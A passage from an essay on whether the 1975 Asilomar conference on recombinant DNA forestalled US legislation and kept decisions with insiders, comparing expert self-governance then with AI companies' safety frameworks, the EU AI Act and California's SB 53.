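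The main House bill of 1977, H.R. 7897, came from Representative Paul Rogers's health subcommittee. It gave the secretary of HEW the power of inspection and did not go as far as Kennedy's plan. When it stalled, the subcommittee's staff wrote a shorter bill for 1978. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman's staff paper on that proposal, describes it as a two-year interim measure. The bill would have set up a commission too, but only to study the subject.

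| | S. 1217 as introduced, April 1977 | S. 1217 as Kennedy revised it | House interim bill, early 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Secretary of HEW | A new federal commission | Secretary of HEW |
| Checks on laboratories | Licences, registration of projects, inspections | Licences and inspections | Inspections, which local safety committees could carry out |
| Penalties | Suspension or loss of licence | Loss of licence; fines up to $10,000 a day per violation | Suspension of HEW grants, a $5,000 civil fine or a court injunction |
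| Stricter local rules | Allowed if the secretary granted an exemption | Allowed | Allowed only if necessary to protect health or the environment |

The bills hardly differed on laboratory precautions. According to Zimmerman, nobody in Congress ever proposed safety standards other than the NIH Guidelines. The scientists could no longer control whether Congress would debate a law, but they had already written most of its technical content.

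### The scientists' campaign

Many scientists paid little attention to Congress until early 1977. On 23 February, NIH invited scientific leaders to hear passages from the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. Two weeks later the National Academy of Sciences held a public forum in Washington, where protesters sang "We shall not be cloned". Fredrickson's history credits the two events with ending the scientists' indifference, which means that NIH, whose own rules were at stake, had helped to alert them.

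That June the Gordon Conference, the research meeting where scientists had first raised the alarm in 1973, sent Congress a letter with 137 signatures opposing Kennedy's bill. Singer also testified against federal bills. Outside science, Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that might have been expected to side with Kennedy, condemned his bill as a threat to free inquiry.

The clearest evidence that lobbying could stop a law comes from New York, where the state legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977. Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped plan Asilomar, lobbied furiously against it with other biologists. Governor Hugh Carey vetoed the bill that summer as a restriction of academic freedom, and McElheny credits the biologists' appeal to him for the veto. The NIH Guidelines had been in force for a year by then, but they had not kept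 the legislature from passing the bill.

The lobbying in Washington was less single-minded, because some universities wanted a federal law. *Red Tape and DNA*, Chira's June 1978 report for the *Harvard Crimson*, describes how Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which sent a newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a lobbyist. After its troubles with Cambridge, Harvard wanted uniform national standards that would override local ones, and it withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened that provision. Representative Harley Staggers, who chaired the parent committee of Rogers's subcommittee, asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a replacement. So although scientists campaigned hard against Kennedy's commission, they and their employers did not simply lobby against regulation.

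Zimmerman thought that most objections from outside Congress came from scientists who did not understand administrative law and assumed that any federal role would mean repression. He was defending his own side's bill, but the interim measure he described was mild and still failed, which suggests that fear of Kennedy's commission cannot fully explain why no law passed.

### New evidence about the risk

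While the scientists lobbied, expert opinion about the danger was changing. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed old and new findings, mainly to judge whether *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, could become an epidemic germ if it acquired a piece of foreign DNA. They thought this very unlikely, because K-12 had lived in laboratories for decades and could not establish itself in a normal human gut.

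Stanley Cohen's laboratory at Stanford supplied a different argument. Many people had feared recombinant DNA because they thought it created combinations unknown in nature. Cohen and his colleague Shing Chang found that a restriction enzyme could cut and rejoin DNA inside living *E. coli*, producing some of the same combinations researchers made in test tubes. If bacteria had been doing this for millions of years, the new experiments were less novel than they seemed. Critics could reply that Cohen and Chang had specially treated the bacteria to make them take up DNA, so the result showed that such combinations could form but not how often they did outside a laboratory.

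These findings changed the views of people who had called for caution. In April 1977 Curtiss, who had once urged colleagues to accept tighter restrictions, circulated a letter to the NIH director arguing for looser ones. By late that year, signatories of the 1974 letter were ready to call their original fear about new genes spreading through *E. coli* premature and probably unwarranted. They opposed both S. 1217 and H.R. 7897, and suggested that HEW might use its existing powers over disease-causing microbes if the public remained anxious.

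Some of the evidence was older, however. At Asilomar, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith had presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson thought the debate there had moved too fast for participants to absorb such points, and he regretted that the Guidelines had not drawn on more experts on infection. By 1977 the same argument had better support, and scientists facing a bill had a strong reason to publicise it.

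### Kennedy's retreat and the end of the bills

In September 1977 Kennedy put off action on S. 1217, citing the new evidence, including Cohen's work, as a reason to reconsider. This was the most important reversal in the history of the legislation, because he had been the most powerful supporter of a strong law. Nothing suggests he had decided that the Asilomar participants were right to make the rules themselves.

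Only weeks later, an incident in California revived the case for a law. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that RAC had approved but the director of NIH had not yet certified. They learned of the mistake on 1 March 1977, destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with a certified plasmid after 18 April. The laboratory's directors announced their success at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach. NIH learned the details because a reporter from *Science* called.

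Senator Adlai Stevenson III questioned the scientists and NIH at a hearing on 8 November. He warned the researchers that if regulation followed, they would have brought it on their colleagues. Fredrickson, who also testified, came away thinking self-governance was close to failing. He concluded privately that unless NIH got a mild federal law within six months that overrode conflicting local rules, it would have to abandon the attempt at self-regulation.

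That view helps to explain why he joined congressional staff and administration officials in informal talks about a compromise in December, and then endorsed the House interim bill as the most promising proposal yet for setting national standards. He was in charge of the scientists' rules, and by then he favoured putting them into a statute, though he disliked Kennedy's version.

The compromise bill got out of committee, and in June 1978 the House seemed likely to consider it soon. The Senate was the larger obstacle. Kennedy wanted towns and states to remain free to set stricter standards, but many influential senators disagreed. Aides told Chira that Kennedy was losing enthusiasm for his own bill. In late May, he and Stevenson had asked HEW whether it could impose the Guidelines on everyone under section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which covers communicable disease. HEW replied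 that its lawyers doubted it could and that it preferred a new law.

Meanwhile NIH was preparing to relax the Guidelines. Pamela Lippe of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, called this a political attempt to soften the standards before legislation took effect. Bernard Talbot, a spokesman for NIH, replied that the proposals were a year old and predated the current bills. The House bill would have adopted whatever version of the safety standards was in force, so by relaxing its own rules first, NIH would also have relaxed the law. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, said he had heard the director of NIH say he wanted the revisions approved before a law took effect. King was a critic of the research, so his account comes from only one side of the dispute, but it describes an effort to weaken a law rather than prevent one.

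The Ninety-fifth Congress ended in 1978 without passing any of the recombinant DNA bills, and the relaxed Guidelines took effect in January 1979. HEW then asked agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers to apply the Guidelines to private laboratories.

### Why no bill passed

Asilomar did not fully satisfy Congress. Kennedy and Javits still asked for wider controls in July 1976, and members introduced a dozen bills in the following Congress. Berg remembered Bumpers telling the Senate that recombinant DNA research was the most dangerous work ever undertaken in the country. Some members trusted scientists to regulate themselves, as the National Library of Medicine notes, but they were one faction among several.

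Asilomar may instead have provoked Congress. Cohen complained in 1977 that people had mistaken an unprecedented act of caution for a sign that danger was imminent or likely. Fredrickson similarly wrote in his history that the scientists' decision to pause was honourable but "gave rise to dangerous overreaction and exploitation". There is probably some truth in this, since few legislators would have heard of plasmids in 1975 if the scientists had said nothing. But the subject would not have stayed quiet for long. Companies were beginning to use the technique, environmental groups were active, and someone outside the field would probably have raised the same questions with less sympathy for the researchers.

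If Asilomar did help to provoke the bills, lobbying is the natural explanation for their failure. New York supports this explanation, because biologists there persuaded the governor to stop restrictions that the legislature had voted for. It is harder to tell why the federal bills failed. Kennedy retreated three months after the Gordon Conference letter, but he also had new evidence, and the scientists' appeals consisted largely of that evidence. Since the scientists who lobbied had also made the findings, it may be pointless to try to separate the influence of the lobbying from that of the findings.

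The historian Susan Wright is the main critic of the idea that science alone settled the matter. In *Molecular Politics*, Wright (1994) treats risk assessment as part of the political contest and devotes a chapter to what she calls the derailing of legislation. In her account, Falmouth and two similar meetings, at Bethesda in Maryland and Ascot in England, narrowed a broad question about hazards to whether K-12 could become an epidemic pathogen. Advocates of the research then presented agreement on this point as if experts had found the whole field safe, although other possibilities, such as the transfer of foreign genes to hardier strains of bacteria, had received less attention. That presentation reached Congress when it could do the most damage to the bills.

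Her criticism of how scientists used the evidence is persuasive. Fredrickson's own description of Falmouth confirms that it dealt with K-12. NIH had planned an experiment to measure one of the risks directly, but was defending it in court until March 1978, six months after Kennedy changed course. Kennedy may have heard a one-sided summary, but its conclusion may still have been correct. Most of the experiments used K-12, so the narrow question about it was also the most urgent, and no recombinant organism has since caused an epidemic.

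But the new evidence only partly explains why no law passed, because many officials still wanted one after hearing it. President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, argued for one at the November hearing. Fredrickson endorsed a bill early in 1978, and HEW was still asking for legislation that spring. The case for a large new agency had weakened, but a modest law to bring private companies under the existing Guidelines remained popular, so its failure needs another explanation.

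Division within Congress is the best explanation for why no federal law passed. Zimmerman describes how many amendments on small points of procedure slowed the 1977 bills in committee until they stopped, "perhaps, through sheer inertia". McElheny adds that the chairmen of the House committee and its subcommittee disliked each other. The dispute over local rules then set Kennedy against Harvard, the House and many of his own colleagues. The National Library of Medicine attributes the lack of a law to these divisions. The divisions explain how a bill with broad support could die, but a divided Congress still passes laws when members think that failing to act would be dangerous. By 1978 few members thought so, partly because of the new evidence and partly because most laboratories were already following the Guidelines.

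In an interview that Grace reproduces, Berg gave another explanation. He said that once Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded, existed and sold shares, politicians saw a valuable industry and no longer wanted to prohibit it. The dates only partly support this. Genentech began in 1976, before most of the bills, and by November 1977 its money had helped Boyer's team to make a hormone in bacteria. But the company first sold shares to the public in 1980, two years after the bills had died, so the sale can't have stopped them. Commercial hopes may still have made Congress less hostile, and McElheny also recalls that politicians feared losing the industry to Japan.

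Not all the writers who view Asilomar more favourably claim that it prevented a law. Grace comes closest. She thinks the scientists won public trust by being open about the hazards and accepting limits on their own work, which calmed fears that might have led outsiders to take control. She counts avoiding regulation as a benefit for the scientists but leaves open whether it was good for society. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on RAC, argues in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the conference and the committee should be judged together. He thinks they delayed research by two or three years at most, and he considers that delay reasonable given what anyone knew in 1975. He also suggests that the threat of a new agency may have slowed the relaxation of the Guidelines, which would mean that Congress influenced the scientists' rules without passing a law.

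Asilomar therefore helped prevent a federal law only indirectly. The conference led to the NIH Guidelines, which by 1977 already covered most of the research that Congress wanted to control. A statute would have added penalties and inspections and extended the rules to a small number of private laboratories. In terms of Maxwell and colleagues' theory, the scientists had already provided so much of what a law would bring that its supporters had less reason to fight for the rest. When the evidence of danger weakened and the bills were held up by disputes over procedure and local control, their supporters could drop them without leaving the field unregulated. Asilomar made it easier for Congress to give up, but without the lobbying, the new findings and the disputes in Congress, the United States would probably have had a recombinant DNA law by 1978, with the scientists' own Guidelines written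 into it.

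## Whether Asilomar kept decisions with insiders

Some of Asilomar's critics object mainly that even a federal law would have enforced the scientists' own view of the danger. They argue that a small group of researchers had settled the important questions before Congress took an interest. They say the organisers chose who attended and defined the issue as laboratory safety, and that policymakers kept to that definition for years while the public and the law could only react.

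### The guest list

Dworkin (1978), one of the lawyers who spoke at the meeting, made an early version of this complaint in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*. Dworkin counted about thirty-five scientists for every lawyer, and one of the four lawyers was married to an organiser. The participants had come to recommend policy, but the programme covered it only in a short slot on Monday afternoon and in the Wednesday evening session. If someone raised policy during the scientific talks, the chair ignored the question or ruled it out of order. Speakers did keep repeating that scientists had to avoid outside control.

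The vote on the final morning troubled Dworkin too. Participants proposed amendments so quickly that he could hardly write them down, and anyone who asked to hear one again was reminded of the noon deadline. Lederberg complained that the organisers were "railroading" the meeting. Dworkin compared it to a New England town meeting of the 17th or 18th century, in which a few leading men made the proposals and their neighbours, who had to go on living together, approved them.

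The fiercest critics of the research did not attend. Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues wrote *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA* (1975) on behalf of a group within Science for the People. They did not believe that molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone", and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a larger part in the decision. According to Fredrickson, participants received copies on the Wednesday morning but never formally discussed the letter. The nine signatories, themselves geneticists and molecular biologists at Harvard, MIT and Boston University, knew the science as well as the participants did but disagreed with them about who else should decide.

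Berg had invited Jonathan Beckwith, one of the signatories, so the organisers had not simply shut these critics out. Dworkin thought the critics had good reason to stay away. Unless they could block the statement or turn it against the research, attending would have lent their authority to a decision they opposed. Staying away left them free to attack it but also made the scientists' agreement look broader than it was.

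In his history of the controversy, which Fredrickson summarises, Krimsky criticised the choice of participants, the unclear way they reached decisions, the limits on discussion, the lack of public involvement and the handling of dissent. He suggested that the organisers could have asked health organisations to nominate experts on infectious disease, invited papers from anyone, and approached environmental and workplace safety groups. He admitted that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues.

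Asilomar needed specialists to judge technical questions, such as whether a crippled bacterium could survive in the gut, and this is the usual defence of its guest list. But many of the people Berg invited were specialists in the wrong subject. Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad" because so few had handled dangerous germs. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the absence of ecologists. The need for expertise is therefore a better argument for Krimsky's longer list than for Berg's.

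Defenders also point out that journalists were in the room. Their presence made the meeting far more open than an ordinary scientific conference, and they taped the debates. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the scientists' responsibility as a "speech act" performed in front of witnesses. The journalists were witnesses in this sense, since they could report the scientists' decisions only after the meeting, when their readers could not influence it.

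Dworkin objected to letting scientists choose the controls on scientists, though he did not think the organisers had behaved badly. They had halted their own work, warned the public and risked their colleagues' anger, and he doubted that any of them had benefited. But he thought people would always be able to call such scientists foxes guarding a chicken coop, and that even scrupulous scientists could not disprove the charge.

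### The questions left off the agenda

Critics also point to the subjects that the organisers set aside. In *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the relationship between science and democracy, oppose Asilomar as a model for gene editing. They write that the organisers explicitly excluded ethics and biosecurity (including biological weapons). Ecological effects received little attention. The participants did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, because they felt unable to assess the risks reliably, and they did not discuss patents or the effects on farmers. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), a campaign site critical of genetic engineering, describes the focus as "on the means, not the ends" and adds human genetic intervention to the excluded subjects.

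Commercial use was not on the agenda, although Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder* that company representatives attended. Fredrickson's list of participants includes scientists from General Electric, the Merck Institute and the drug company G.D. Searle.

The largest omission was the question of whether to do the research at all. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the debate's effects around Boston, describes the conference as concerned with the conditions under which work should proceed. Dworkin recalled that the idea of not doing the research never came up. He did not think the organisers had suppressed it. By February 1975 the technique existed and had generated so much excitement that the question would have been pointless. He concluded that a meeting of experts comes too late to decide whether research should be done, because experts meet only once there is something to discuss.

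The organisers could reply that a narrow agenda made agreement possible. Berg later attributed the conference's success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. The record supports him, since the participants only just agreed on containment levels before the noon deadline, even though most of them wanted the work to resume. If they had also had to agree on biological weapons and altering human heredity, they would almost certainly have left without any safety rules.

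This is a good defence of what the participants did in four days, but it doesn't explain why nobody arranged for other people to take up the subjects they left out. Jasanoff and colleagues have a stronger argument on this point. They object mainly to treating the scientists' list of risks as complete, which made anyone who later raised a different concern seem not to understand the science.

### How long the narrow framing lasted

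The critics' complaint depends largely on the organisers' definition of the problem having lasted beyond 1975. In *Molecular Politics*, Wright discusses the American and British controls of 1976 under the heading "Variations on the Asilomar Legacy". In the United States, the people who wrote the detailed rules also came largely from the field. Science for the People complained that most members of the NIH panel were already using recombinant DNA techniques or planning to. One of them, Sidney Udenfriend, director of the Roche Institute for Molecular Biology, feared that if non-scientists could question this work, "we'll open ourselves up to all kinds of things".

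Jasanoff and colleagues trace Asilomar's framing into the 1980s. The Reagan administration regulated the products of genetic engineering under existing laws instead of regulating the process, so laboratory research faced little oversight beyond the containment rules. Activists had to sue to make officials comply with requirements such as environmental impact statements when approving genetically modified crops for planting. Jasanoff and colleagues interpret the long international dispute over these crops as the public reopening questions that Asilomar had excluded.

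However, outsiders did gain some influence over the rules. Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* describes how the NIH panel had to reconsider its first guidelines after outside criticism, before adopting a new version in December 1975. The critics were not satisfied, and the group protested in a letter to the panel that NIH had "brushed aside" many people's objections.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a stronger counterexample. The city halted some experiments in 1976, then set up a review board of residents with no professional interest in the research, including a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a homemaker. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from both sides over more than four months. It then allowed the work to proceed under stricter conditions than NIH required, such as monitoring for escaped organisms and studying residents' health. The city adopted these conditions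 as an ordinance. Krimsky, who served on the board, thought the review proved that ordinary citizens could understand a complicated technical dispute and reach a sensible decision.

The narrow framing also persisted in the board's work, because the city council had asked it to consider only health and safety. The board could therefore do little about who would benefit from genetic engineering or how people might misuse it. Its members knew this, and their report called for a broader debate and warned against settling such matters "within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". Science for the People admired the board but doubted that other cities could count on choosing one so independent. Cambridge also had an unusual number of dissenting scientists to advise it.

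National rules eventually changed too. RAC opened its meetings to the public, and in 1978 it gained lay members. Jasanoff and colleagues call this token representation and question whether it affected policy. They also say that the scientific community made the change to appease critics while legislation was a threat. If so, insiders were again forestalling regulation, this time by giving up a little control to avoid losing more to Congress. The lay members may still have improved the committee, even if they were added for political reasons.

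The process that followed Asilomar differed most from the conference itself in how it treated human genetic modification. *Governing with public engagement*, a paper on human genome editing, traces two precedents to the Asilomar-era guidelines: testing new treatments in the laboratory and in animals before trying them on people, and letting the public review and comment on new human uses. In *Splicing Life* (1982), a presidential commission then set out policy on altering inherited genes. So the organisers left the question out in 1975, but it came back through the institutions that grew out of their meeting. Its return weakens the claim that Asilomar fixed the agenda for good, although it took several years and much outside pressure.

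### Whether law has to follow science

People who defend self-governance often say that law lags behind science. Hurlbut argues that this belief is partly a legacy of Asilomar. He sees in it a division of responsibility in which scientists discover something, decide what is at stake and tell everyone else when a response is needed. Legislators start work only then. If everyone accepts this arrangement, the law will always be late, and people can cite its lateness as a reason to trust scientists with the next technology.

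*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) summarises the result as regulators and the public "forever playing catch-up". In his 2018 presentation *Principles for Moving Forward, Lessons from Looking Back*, Hurlbut applied similar reasoning to gene editing. He called the statement that editing inherited genes "is going to happen" a self-fulfilling prophecy, since people who believe it will focus on managing the technology and stop asking whether to allow it.

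The same belief is common in debates about AI. A Lawfare article on AI companions says that AI is outpacing legislative cycles and advises lawmakers to resist passing hasty laws. Hurlbut's argument does not prove this advice wrong. It concerns the effects of believing that technology changes faster than legislatures, and that belief could be self-serving and still be true.

Hurlbut's history is persuasive only up to a point. Dworkin began his 1978 essay by saying that legal institutions necessarily learn of scientific developments after they happen, yet he opposed leaving decisions to scientists and concluded that society needed new institutions able to act earlier. So one can believe that law lags behind science without accepting insider control. The Cambridge case, however, supports Hurlbut. The city council intervened while Harvard was still planning its new laboratory, which suggests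 that a legislature can act early if it does not wait for scientists to invite it.

In *Taking responsibility*, published in *Science* for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy is an approach to self-regulation more than any specific rule. That approach may win scientists public acquiescence and autonomy in the short run, he writes, but it has ultimately produced "reactive distrust". As examples, the essay he wrote with Jasanoff and Saha cites the Human Genome Project, which had to pay for research on its own ethical implications to show that it deserved public money, and embryonic stem cell scientists, who later accepted a new layer of oversight committees. Neither step should have been necessary if Asilomar had secured lasting trust.

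The short-term gain was smaller than this suggests. Distillations reports that by 1977 Berg was telling a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many colleagues. The long-term harm is also hard to measure. Jasanoff and colleagues acknowledge that biomedicine gained more political acceptance than agricultural biotechnology, though both grew out of the same research and the same conference. Something besides Asilomar must explain the difference. People may accept more risk for a medicine that could save their lives than for a cheaper crop. New oversight can also be a sign of healthy accountability, so it is weak evidence that trust has failed.

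Even if insiders had too much control at Asilomar, how much control others should have is a separate question. In *Regulating Genome Editing*, Cavaliere, Devolder and Giubilini (2019) compare an "elitist" approach, in which theorists work out what policies people would prefer under certain assumptions, with a "democratic" approach, which they attribute to Jasanoff and others and which relies on the attitudes people actually express. They find a serious shortcoming in each and propose combining the two.

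### Scientists and companies as insiders

In February 2025, the American Association for the Advancement of Science held a session on Asilomar subtitled "Who is in the room when we talk about AI?", according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar's legacy* (2025). In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had held an invitation-only AI conference at Asilomar, the site of the original meeting. The conference produced 23 voluntary principles for AI, which thousands of people and organisations have signed.

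Blue and Hogan say the institute used those principles to promote longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to the welfare of people in the distant future. They also say the process gave the public little chance to take part and strengthened the industry's control over AI governance. In their view, attention to a possible superintelligence distracted people from harms that researchers had already documented, including poor working conditions, surveillance, racial and sexual discrimination, environmental damage and the growth of corporate power.

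The evidence on participation is the most convincing. The institute published the talks from the 2017 conference, but outsiders could not influence the agenda, and prominent critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender were absent. In 1975, too, the public could learn about the decisions but had no part in them. However, the 2017 conference invited economists, lawyers and philosophers, so its guest list was broader than Berg's in at least one respect.

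The charge of distraction is weaker. By Blue and Hogan's account, one session asked how automation could increase prosperity without leaving people short of income or purpose, so the organisers had not ignored labour. Blue and Hogan also fault the 1975 conference for keeping to risks that experts understood, and the 2017 conference for dwelling on risks that nobody understood. Both criticisms can be fair, but they suggest that discussing a different kind of risk will not satisfy the critics, because they object in both cases to a small group choosing which risks to discuss.

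Blue and Hogan's third charge depends on the difference between university scientists and companies. Berg drew the same distinction in 2008. He advised scientists from publicly funded institutions to work with the public on regulation as early as possible, and warned that once corporate scientists dominated a field it would "simply be too late". Participants at a 2000 meeting on Asilomar's legacy had similarly concluded that commercial interests in genetics now undermined the legitimacy of scientific self-governance.

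The scientists of 1975 had a personal stake in the decision, since they wanted to resume work their careers depended on, and Cohen and Boyer later received a patent on their cloning method. But the biologists who voted at Asilomar were largely deciding about their own experiments, and most depended on a public agency for money. Curtiss, for example, pledged to stop certain work and could do so himself.

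Different people hold those powers inside a frontier developer. The executives who sign a promise such as the Joint Commitment control what the company trains and sells, and they answer to investors. Researchers and other staff outside management usually know more about a particular model, but they cannot commit the company to anything. They can raise objections, refuse a task, resign or speak publicly, and they may lose their jobs for some of these choices. Blue and Hogan cite Google's firing of Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who both worked on AI ethics, as a sign that good principles may do little to change a company's practices. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* addressed their request to the US government, which suggests they did not expect to settle the matter at work.

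When executives make a promise on behalf of thousands of researchers, the company is governing itself, but its scientists hardly are. One advantage is that a chief executive can bind the entire workforce. Dworkin thought Asilomar's basic failing was that its participants could not bind anyone, including colleagues who had stayed at home. But the chief executive can usually withdraw the promise too, and staff who disagree may have no more say in that than the public does.

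The choice of risks matters as much for companies as it did for biologists. Most safety frameworks focus on catastrophic dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon. A developer could pass every test in such a framework and still put many people out of work or dominate a market. Companies could defend this focus as Berg did, by arguing that they may agree about weapons when they could never agree about wages or market share, and that governments already have labour and competition laws for those subjects. That defence is reasonable as long as nobody treats the companies' agreement as a reason to ignore the other subjects.

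The biologists' focus on laboratory safety kept the question of whether to build the technology at all off the agenda, but fear of catastrophe has brought it closer to the centre of debate about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, so that experts could develop safety rules. Blue and Hogan criticise the letter for offering society a "chance to adapt" to AI instead of a chance to shape it. Even so, the proposed pause goes further than anything the Asilomar participants discussed, since they met to restart their work. Safety frameworks are closer to the 1975 approach, because they mostly set conditions for continuing.

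Insiders can also influence policy by controlling evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the existing evidence on AI is biased, and that demanding too much proof before regulating can make it harder to gather the information that good policy needs. Similarly, in 1977 the scientists who judged the danger of recombinant DNA were often the ones who wanted to use it. Government reviewers could at least read their grant applications. A company that pays for its own research can keep much more of it private, so outsiders may struggle even to learn which questions it hasn't studied.

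Judging by Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, many people may not much mind who decides. Defenders of self-governance could reasonably argue from this that insiders may write the rules if the rules work. Hurlbut might answer that people accepted Asilomar in the same way at first, but only until they began to ask about things the scientists had left out.

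## Whether expert norms are faster and fit the technology better

People who want insiders to write the rules usually argue that such rules work better than a statute. They say that experts can put rules in place sooner than a legislature can, understand the technology better, and can revise the rules as evidence comes in, and that the people who have to follow the rules accept them. Fredrickson relied on several of these arguments when he insisted on guidelines rather than binding regulations for recombinant DNA. According to the National Library of Medicine, he thought that scientists used to freedom in their research would accept guidelines more readily, and that NIH could revise them more easily as the field changed. He also thought NIH needed no new machinery beyond RAC, because scientists already knew and supported the practice of letting panels of NIH experts decide.

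### The pacing problem

The argument about speed starts from the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than legislatures and regulators can respond. *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* (Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott, 2009) explains the problem in the context of nanotechnology. Congress has far more issues than it can handle and is often deadlocked, so it deals with a technology only when events briefly make it a priority, and may not return to it for years or decades. Agencies are slow too, because they must produce elaborate analyses for each new rule and then defend it in court.

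A US law on food additives is a well-known example of legislation that lagged behind the science. In 1958 Congress banned any additive that caused cancer in animals. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but the courts stopped them, and Congress did not update the law until 1996.

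Marchant and colleagues list four harms that slow law can cause, taken from the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses. A new risk may go unrestricted. It may be unclear how an existing law applies to a new product. An old rule may cover too much or too little. The technology may also make an old rule obsolete.

They did not conclude that scientists should regulate themselves. Surveys suggested that the public would trust nanotechnology only if government had an active and formal role, and they thought some regulation was necessary for that reason alone. They proposed that a statute could expire on a fixed date or require regular independent reviews, which would force legislators to reconsider it.

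Gervais (2010), in *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies*, argues that the less developed a technology is, the more likely regulation is to fail. He calls a technology inchoate if it is far from fully developed and can evolve in unpredictable directions, and he concludes that regulators should treat such technologies differently and probably regulate them less. But experts cannot reliably predict those directions either, as the biologists of 1975 found. His argument therefore better supports making rules easy to change than letting any particular group write them.

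### How long each set of rules took

The biologists' moratorium began with the letter of July 1974. Interim rules followed seven months after the letter, and the NIH Guidelines 23 months after it. Congress had still passed no law on the research at the end of 1978.

That record favours the experts, but Fredrickson, a federal official, finished their work. If he had waited for the final environmental impact statement, which NIH completed in October 1977, the Guidelines would have taken 39 months.

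Anthropic published the first AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, about ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI followed in December. The European Commission had proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, but the Act did not enter into force until 1 August 2024. Its bans on a few uses applied from February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The 2021 proposal contained no rules written for general-purpose models. Legislators had to catch up by adding them during the negotiations, which is consistent with the pacing problem.

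Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act leaves much of the detail to European standards bodies, whose committees consist largely of industry experts, and they had missed an April 2025 deadline. So part of the delay came from work that legislators had delegated to experts.

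California moved faster than the biologists and NIH if the count starts with SB 53, its law on frontier developers, but took the same 23 months if it starts with an earlier bill. State senator Scott Wiener introduced that stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

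| Rules | Counting from | Took effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on recombinant DNA | Letter of July 1974 | July 1974 | None |
| Interim rules based on Asilomar | Letter of July 1974 | February 1975 | 7 months |
| NIH Guidelines | Letter of July 1974 | June 1976 | 23 months |
| Anthropic's first safety framework | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | September 2023 | 10 months |
| EU AI Act | Proposal of April 2021 | August 2024, then in stages | 39 months |
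| California's SB 53 | Bill of January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| The same, including SB 1047 | Bill of February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months |

These figures depend on the starting points. A company drafts its framework in private, so outsiders can't tell when the work began, and ChatGPT's release is only a rough substitute for that date. More people also had to agree to the EU AI Act, which needed the consent of a parliament and a majority of national governments, while Anthropic needed that of its own leaders. Some of the extra time went to getting agreement from people the rules were meant to protect. California's legislators could work quickly in 2025 partly because the companies had already published frameworks that a law could refer to.

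Expert norms came first in both fields, by months or a few years. That lead matters most when a danger is new and there are no rules. Once norms exist, it is a weaker argument for keeping them in place of law. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* makes this point about AI, warning that soft law was never meant to be permanent and that treating it as permanent could produce a decade of voluntary commitments without enforceable accountability.

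### How well the rules fitted the danger

Legislators make technical mistakes that experts would not. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, bills in five US states defined human cloning so badly that they appeared to outlaw identical twins and to permit the laboratory technique they were meant to ban. In 2004, Mendocino County, California, passed an ordinance on genetically modified organisms that wrongly defined DNA as a complex protein.

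The biologists made no mistakes of that kind, but their first rules still fitted the danger poorly because they were stricter than the later evidence required. By January 1979 no such experiment had caused harm, and NIH eased the rules for *E. coli* that month.

The Guidelines started out strict, although people who distrust self-governance usually expect insiders to write lenient rules. Starting strict was reasonable while nobody could rule out a disaster. But the experts did not know how dangerous the work was, partly because few of them specialised in infectious disease.

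Frontier developers have sometimes been cautious too. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter of the two sets of protections it then used, although it had not established that the model was capable enough to need them. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that many users found the safeguards on Fable 5, then its most capable widely available model, too broad. It published the statement because the US government had just decided that those safeguards were not good enough.

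That disagreement shows that technical knowledge is only a limited reason to leave decisions to experts. Anthropic probably knew more about Fable's safeguards than anyone else. But whether a safeguard is adequate also depends on how much risk people should accept, and a company that loses customers when its model refuses a request has a stake in the answer. The biologists' caution delayed their own experiments, while a cautious company loses sales that its competitors can pick up.

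### Easy revision and easy weakening

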